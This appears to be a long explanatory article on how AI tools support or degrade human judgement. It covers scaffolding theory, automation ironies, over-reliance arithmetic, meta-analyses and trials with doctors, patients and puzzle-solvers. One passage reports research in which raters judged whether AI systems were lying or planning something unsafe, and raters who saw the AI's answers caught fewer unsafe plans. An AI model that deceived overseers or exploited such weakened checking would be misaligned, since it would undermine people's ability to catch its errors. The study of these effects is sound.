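# Epistemic scaffolding: how AI tools for thinking improve or degrade human judgement

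## What does it mean for a tool to support reasoning?

Epistemic scaffolding is help that supports a person's own reasoning. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots can provide it, but they can also supply conclusions that people adopt without thinking. For example, two students might each use a chatbot to work out 5/6 − 1/3. One types "answer?" and gets 1/2 back. The other's chatbot asks which denominator the two fractions could share, and the student chooses six, rewrites 1/3 as 2/6, and subtracts to get 3/6, or 1/2. The problem comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues, who tested what people can do once the chatbot is taken away.

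Both students hand in the same correct answer, so a teacher who saw only that answer could not tell them apart. One might do better than the other on the next problem, without a chatbot, but the first student could also study the 1/2 and work out where it came from. Whether a tool supports reasoning therefore depends on how the person uses it as well as how it behaves.

### Scaffolding and fading

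The word "scaffolding" comes from developmental psychology. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied a tutor who helped 30 children aged three to five fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid, a task the children could not do alone. The tutor took charge of the parts that a child could not yet manage, so the child could concentrate on the parts within reach. They called this process scaffolding, and expected it to help the child both finish the task and become competent much faster than by working alone.

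In *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, Wood (2002) later sorted the tutor's help into five levels. From least to most help, the tutor can make a general remark, such as "You have a go"; give a specific hint, such as telling the child to look for the next biggest blocks; point while speaking; narrow the next step to a choice between two options; or demonstrate it. At each level the tutor takes over a little more of the work. For example, the child has less searching to do among the blocks when the tutor points than after a spoken hint alone. Under Wood's rule for moving between levels, the tutor gives more help at once if the learner is still in trouble after some help, and less next time if the learner succeeds. Wood calls help that follows this rule contingent, and treats every move as a guess about how much the learner needs.

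Fading means gradually withdrawing help as a person becomes able to do without it. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the term to a 1989 work by Collins, Brown and Newman, who described a master doing less and less as the learner acquires the skill. Pea considers fading part of the definition of scaffolding and uses "distributed intelligence" for cases where the support is permanent, meaning that people and their tools accomplish something jointly. Van de Pol and colleagues (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of research and also listed fading among the key characteristics of scaffolding, along with contingency and the transfer of responsibility to the learner.

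Much educational software has been called scaffolding without meeting this demanding standard. Pea observed that the science-teaching programs of the early 2000s offered prompts and templates but did not assess what each student could already do. A student who filled in a template separating observations from interpretations might merely be "parroting" the form. Pea's test was whether the student still made the distinction after the program was gone.

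A chatbot can at least respond to what a student has just written, but it still has to time its help, a problem Wood found extremely difficult. Nobody can say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle before getting help. The commercial tutoring programs that Wood examined stepped in after a fixed time or a fixed number of failed attempts. Wood and a colleague, Heather Wood, built a program that gave help only on request, as most chatbots do now. The learner then has to decide when to ask, and may decide badly, because children who know less are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it and less able to use it when they get it. Wood also conceded that fully contingent tutoring is rare in everyday life and almost impossible, even for people.

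### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental effort. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it slightly more widely, as physical action that changes a task's mental demands, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. According to a summary of the review in Neuroscience News, *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people offload when they believe the aid will work better than their own ability, and that belief is sometimes mistaken.

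Offloading and scaffolding overlap. In the early pyramid studies, Wood often saw mothers rest a hand over a block to keep the child from becoming absorbed in it. The mother was doing some of the child's work of ignoring distractions. This was still scaffolding, because the child went on choosing and placing the other blocks, and the mother could lift her hand later. It is therefore more useful to ask which effort a tool saves, and whether the person needed the practice, than whether it saves effort at all. A student learning to subtract fractions probably loses little by using a calculator for the multiplication, but a good deal by having a chatbot find the common denominator.

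### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) gives the standard version of this distinction. Effects *with* a technology are changes in what people can do while they use it. Effects *of* a technology are changes that remain when they work without it, which the paper calls a "cognitive residue". Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, uses the example of a pianist practising with a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, and having a better sense of rhythm afterwards is an effect of it.

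Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement, so the same tool can leave different residues in two people. They had in mind mainly residues that educators would welcome, but the distinction also covers harmful ones. A pianist who could no longer keep time without a metronome would also be showing an effect of the metronome.

The ability people keep after using a tool may matter less if the tool is always at hand. Pea pointed out that many activities would be impossible without computers, and that it makes no sense to ask how well people do them unaided. For example, nobody expects a meteorologist to predict next week's weather without a computer model. Pea's argument seems right for such cases, but it is weaker when the tool can fail or when someone has to judge whether its output is any good.

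An assessment of an AI tool therefore has to keep three outcomes apart:

- How good is the assisted answer? This is an effect with the tool.
- How well does the person tell good advice from bad? Researchers measure this while the tool is in use, but it draws on what the person knows.
- How well does the person reason unaided afterwards? This is an effect of the tool. Unaided performance means how well someone does a task after the AI has been taken away.

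The student who copied 1/2 got the right answer with help, but we can't tell from that answer whether the student would have noticed a wrong one or could solve the next problem alone.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. That makes four cases.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
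| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, if the person's own answer is wrong |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Some questions have several acceptable answers, so a doctor who chooses an equally sound treatment over the one the AI suggested is not under-relying on it. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

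All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Someone who checks an AI's work carefully but misses the error has also over-relied, though not because of automation bias.

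The quality of an assisted answer is a poor guide to the person's judgement. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 90 of them. Ana always follows the AI and scores 90. Ben rejects eight of its ten wrong answers but also rejects 12 of its right ones, so he scores 78 + 8 = 86. Ana scores higher, though she has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

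Now suppose Ana and Ben use an AI that is right on only 60 of the 100 questions, and Ben is as good at spotting errors as before. Ana's score drops to 60. Ben accepts 52 of the 60 right answers, rejects 32 of the 40 wrong ones, and scores 84. If Ben would have scored 70 alone, he and the weaker AI do better together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity.

The four cells leave out what the person thought before the advice arrived. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten of them judged reliance by the final decision alone. Those studies would count a person who was right from the start and then saw the AI agree as relying appropriately, although the advice didn't test their judgement. Another ten studies used a newer method, which drops the cases where the person and the AI agreed at the outset. It measures how often people switched to the AI's answer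 when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

The choice of method can change a finding. If a person and an AI independently make the same mistake and the person sticks with it, the older method records over-reliance and the newer one records nothing. The newer method also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They did so in 20 of the 22 studies, but outside the laboratory people often see the AI's answer first.

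### The irony of automation

Concern about how supervising a capable machine affects people long predates chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails.

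Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades when operators step in only to handle exceptions. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to be called on when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

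Bainbridge made the same argument about thinking. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and an operator's working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback. An operator who only follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working things out. Bainbridge also wondered whether a display could present information so clearly that the operator takes it in without thinking and learns little about the process.

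Some people also worried at the time that automated plants relied on skills that their operators had built up under manual control, and that later generations would lack. Experienced operators can lose a skill they already had because a machine now does the work, which is called deskilling. Newcomers never acquire the skill, so a study of one group may reveal little about the other.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though the plant uses a computer because it does the job better than they do. Anyone who asks an AI a question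 that they could not answer themselves is in much the same position.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take hands-on control or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they have the least to do. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues in the tribute *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems persist, and connects them to later accidents.

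It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people who must act quickly, and thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has time to think. Studies would need to measure whether such a person loses skill anyway.

### Four statistical terms

People who rely heavily on a chatbot may already have differed from other people before they used it, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a tool or go without it, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. They then remove the tool and give both groups the same test to measure unaided performance.

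A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 60% to 66% is six percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%. A standardised effect size, such as Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A gap of 6 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15 gives an effect size of 0.4. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would, on average, capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval for a difference between groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, but in a small study they may also be compatible with a large one.

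## When do a person and an AI judge better together than either alone?

In the earlier example, Ben and the weaker AI scored higher together than either would have alone, because Ben rejected most of the AI's wrong answers and few of its right ones. How selective a person needs to be for this to happen depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are on their own.

### A formula for assisted accuracy

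Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of some questions correctly, and a person working alone answers a share *h* correctly. The person now sees the AI's advice on each question and either follows it or gives their own answer. Let *f* be how often the person follows the advice when it is right, and *g* how often they follow it when it is wrong. The person can end up with a right answer in three ways:

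- The AI is right and the person follows it. This happens on a share *af* of the questions.
- The AI is right and the person ignores it, but gets the right answer anyway: *a*(1 − *f*)*h*.
- The AI is wrong, the person ignores it, and the person's own answer is right: (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)*h*.

Adding these together gives:

assisted accuracy = *a*[*f* + (1 − *f*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)*h*

The formula assumes that the person's own accuracy is *h* whether or not the AI is right and whether or not the person follows it. That can't be true of yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. The formula is a better fit for questions with many possible answers, such as which illness a patient has.

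Out of 1,000 questions, an AI that is right 90% of the time would get 900 right on its own, and a person who is right 75% of the time would get 750.

| Follows right advice (*f*) | Follows wrong advice (*g*) | AI errors the person corrects | Right AI answers the person spoils | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 15 | 11 | 90.4% |
| 85% | 80% | 15 | 34 | 88.1% |
| 95% | 40% | 45 | 11 | 93.4% |

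In the first row, the person ignores 20 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and gets 15 of those questions right. The person also ignores 45 of the AI's 900 right answers and gets about 11 of those wrong, for a net gain of about four questions. If the same person followed right advice only 85% of the time, the pair would do worse than the AI alone, because the person would ignore more right answers but no more wrong ones. Greater scepticism towards wrong answers, as in the last row, raises the score by three points.

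Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often, so *f* and *g* are the same. The formula then simplifies to *af* + (1 − *f*)*h*, a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers, so a person using the AI's advice this way will never be more accurate than the better of the two alone, however much they trust the AI.

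A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. This requires (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)*h* to be larger than *a*(1 − *f*)(1 − *h*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *h* is the person's, and *f* and *g* are the shares of right and wrong advice the person follows. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, the person must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject right advice.

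### When both make the same mistakes

Questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. When they are, *h* has to be split into two numbers, one for the questions the AI gets right and one for those it gets wrong. Suppose the person still gets 75% of all questions right, but gets 80% right when the AI is right and only 30% when it is wrong. The 90.4% in the table then falls to 89.7%, just below the AI alone, and the 93.4% falls to 90.9%. They fall because the person notices as many of the AI's errors as before but usually can't correct them.

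Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI errors overlap on 3,957 questions. Some were about facts, and others asked whether an AI system was lying or planning something unsafe. Three online raters answered each question, and the most common response counted as their answer. The raters scored 62.5% and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7% of the time, compared with about 76% on the questions it got right.

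The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always chose correctly between them would have scored 78.0%. This large potential gain would probably be smaller on everyday questions, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose material that AI models found difficult.

Other raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before giving their own. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as without help, but they were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. They did better on the questions it got right. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. If the advice was the cause, it made people's errors more like the AI's, and *h* cannot be treated as a fixed property of the people.

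A program could also choose between the two answers, for example by taking the AI's answer unless the raters are more confident. Shi and colleagues tried 260 such set-ups, which scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model scored 68.9% and lay raters scored 49.9%, while the best rule for combining them scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Recognising which answers are wrong seems to be difficult for software as well as for people.

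### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g* (unrelated to the *g* in the formula above), a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

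The result depended on the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

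Which of the two was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

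Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this. Based on the formula, a simpler explanation may also be true, which is that when knowledgeable people ignore advice, their own answer is more likely to be right.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the experiments used programs that sorted cases into categories, and few used language models, the systems behind chatbots. Results may also have been improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023.

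The newest evidence does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

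The second number is less certain than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without the eight most unusual of those experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were small, though a model from another company re-examined the effect sizes from 30 papers and found no errors. The analysis also left out work that had not been peer-reviewed, so its results probably apply more to the models of a year or two ago than to the latest ones.

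Both meta-analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the person and AI together with whichever of the two does better alone. Someone deciding whether to consult an AI often doesn't know beforehand which that will be. For a person who would otherwise work alone, the relevant result is the gain of 0.53.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 questions and no practice, and only ten of the 74 told participants the correct answers as they went along. Combinations tended to do better in those ten, by an estimated 0.34 (interval from just below zero to 0.69), but no study had compared people who received this feedback with people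 who did not. The argument is plausible, because people can't learn which advice to reject if they never find out which advice was wrong, but many real decisions don't offer quick feedback either.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI might be more promising than having the person review everything. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 data, combinations with some division of labour came closer to beating both the person alone and the AI alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because those studies may have differed from the others in several ways.

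### Doctors with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases from real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer.

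The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Many of the physicians may never have seen anything like the answer that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't show that they rejected excellent answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full text of each case, with instructions that they had refined over several attempts. The physicians could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, but five of the 25 had never used it before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and physicians dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

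Later trials have shown somewhat better results for the combination. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a second trial by Goh's group found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients than those without it, though they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that graded diagnosis or management with an overall score, clinicians scored about five percentage points higher with the model. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

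### Patients with chatbots

Members of the public bring less medical knowledge to the conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them written scenarios in which they had fallen ill at home. The ten scenarios covered conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

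When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as those with one. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, although fewer than half of their answers included one.

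Much of the information never reached the models. Relevant conditions came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with more than 90% when the models had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. A doctor would normally ask about the missing details.

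The models sometimes gave wrong advice based on the information they did have. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also lost some of the relevant conditions between the model's replies and their final answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions. In the formula, *a* fell because the models knew less about the case, and *f* and *g* were close because participants could hardly tell good suggestions from bad.

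The scoring may have somewhat exaggerated the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long lists over the short ones that participants gave. The gap was much smaller for the right course of action, where each answer was a single choice. The study took place between August and October 2024, and newer models might ask better questions, but tests without real people would not settle whether they do. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants.

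### Does a human check still help as models improve?

The more accurate an AI is, the more selective a person checking its advice has to be to improve on it. A person who is right 75% of the time needs to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice to improve on an AI that is 90% accurate. That ratio must exceed six if the AI is 95% accurate, and 33 if it is 99% accurate. The possible gain also shrinks as the AI improves. At 99%, even a person who rejected every wrong answer and no right ones would add only three-quarters of a percentage point.

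In some parts of medicine, models already outperform the people who might check them. In a Harvard study reported by Fortune (2026), two physicians compared emergency-room diagnoses without knowing which were the AI's. They judged the diagnoses from OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, to be better than those from two attending physicians. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that where AI is consistently better than physicians, having them correct its errors is likely to make care worse. The essay made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

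The JAMA essay's conclusion follows if physicians cannot be selective enough, and the meta-analyses suggest that people often aren't. Goh's trial supports that conclusion less than it may seem to, because its physicians were not reviewing finished answers from GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians did see the AI's own assessment, and they scored 82% to 85%, which was not significantly different from the AI's 90%.

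Most of these experiments also gave the person and the AI the same written information. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, and so catch errors that the AI could not have avoided from the notes alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, also cautions that studies of this kind do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

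People can still add a good deal to written work. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical soundness of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were four or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. The study was small and used invented scenarios at one hospital, but its findings fit the better results for creative tasks in the 2024 meta-analysis. A person can keep the good parts of a draft and change the rest, but has to accept or replace a diagnosis as a whole.

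Another option is to involve people only where the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. The model scored 37.7%, people alone 28.4%, and people who saw the model's two most likely answers 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers, and they did not get significantly better at the questions the model had got wrong. This approach also misses errors the AI makes confidently.

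Accuracy gives every error the same weight, though errors are rarely equally harmful. A checker who introduces a few harmless errors but stops one fatal prescription may be worth having, even if overall accuracy falls. But the checker must still notice dangerous cases after seeing the AI's answer. When Shi and colleagues asked raters to judge detailed plans by AI agents, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers recognised 81.2%, although they were better than unaided raters at recognising safe plans.

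## Why do people accept wrong answers from an AI?

People who check an AI's work often miss its errors. To measure how often, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so many researchers plant the errors themselves.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking an answer takes a few seconds and only simple addition.

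### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

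Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including the puzzles on which they never opened it. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

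The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If that whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So in about a third of the cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have answered correctly without it, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway. This is only an estimate, because Shaw and Nave did not ask people for their own answers first.

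### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72.3% of the time with it and 74.6% without it. Whether the chatbot was right affected accuracy about equally in both conditions. With the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. People who rarely or never used the chatbot solved 34.0% with the limit and 51.5% without it.

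In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The experiment always combined the pay with the feedback, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

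Wrong advice still hurt people who received pay and feedback. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot, a loss of about 19 points. Other participants lost about 12 points. The comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without a chatbot, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, and their main effect was to make people better at the puzzles.

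In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice, while people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. In the second experiment, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but reasoning ability did not.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a specific task but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the student works out what to calculate. Someone who pastes the whole bat-and-ball puzzle into a chatbot and copies the reply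 does none of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave also intend surrender to be a broader concept than automation bias, because they associate automation bias with particular errors and surrender with a general disposition to depend on the machine.

Other researchers distinguish offloading from surrender differently. If offloading includes any use of an outside aid to save mental effort, surrender is an extreme form of it. Robin Welsch, a professor at Aalto University in Finland, uses "cognitive offloading" for cases where the AI does all of the processing, according to the university's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People may also surrender on purpose, according to *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), an article about software teams, but the article warns that a team may not notice what understanding it is losing.

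A bigger problem is that surrender is a mental process, but the experiments recorded only chats and answers. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly.

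This way of counting can misclassify people. It would count someone as having surrendered if they worked through the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree. It would also count someone as having offloaded even if they ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the puzzle alone. The 73.2% figure is a good measure of over-reliance, but the share of people who stopped thinking is probably lower.

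### When is it sensible to follow an AI?

Following an AI without checking can be a good policy even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the first experiment. Their accuracy would be

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 31.5 + 39.5*a*

People with a chatbot would match the 45.8% that people scored alone if *a*, the share of the time the chatbot is right, were 14.3 divided by 39.5, or about 36%. Any chatbot that is right more often than that would raise average accuracy. In the experiment, the chatbot was sabotaged but still right about half of the time, so people who had it scored about 51% overall, higher than people without it.

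The break-even point depends on how well people do by themselves. The same calculation for the third experiment gives two quite different results.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
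| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

All three figures are based on the assumption that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often however accurate it was, which is unlikely. Even so, current AI models' accuracy on puzzles like these is well above all of these break-even points.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal where the system is statistically better than the person. Nave went further in an interview with The Capitol Forum (2026), saying that it makes sense to surrender to an AI that is right. But people usually have to decide whether to surrender before they know whether the AI is right.

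A sensible person would weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the error × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 cents and checking fixes half the errors. If the AI is wrong half the time, a check is worth five cents. If it is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother. The same 2% error rate would easily justify checking a child's prescription.

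People who defer to an AI sensibly would check its answers more when it is less reliable, when mistakes would do more harm and when checking is easier. They would also be no more confident than the AI's record justifies. People who simply fail to check would accept its answers about equally often regardless of these conditions.

On this standard the evidence from the puzzles is mixed. People rejected more wrong advice when they had money at stake and could see that the chatbot made mistakes, which is sensible. Their confidence is harder to defend, because people with the chatbot were about 26 points more confident than their accuracy justified, compared with about 20 points for people working alone. But they had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had been sabotaged, and may have reasonably expected ChatGPT to get simple puzzles right. A better test would do two things that Shaw and Nave's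 experiments did not: tell some participants that the AI is right half of the time and others that it is right 95% of the time, and ask everyone for their own answer first. If both groups then followed the AI equally often, sensible deference could not be the explanation.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible deference by using an AI that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. Among people with no money at stake, those with AI were right on 9.2% of the questions, compared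 with 27.5% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

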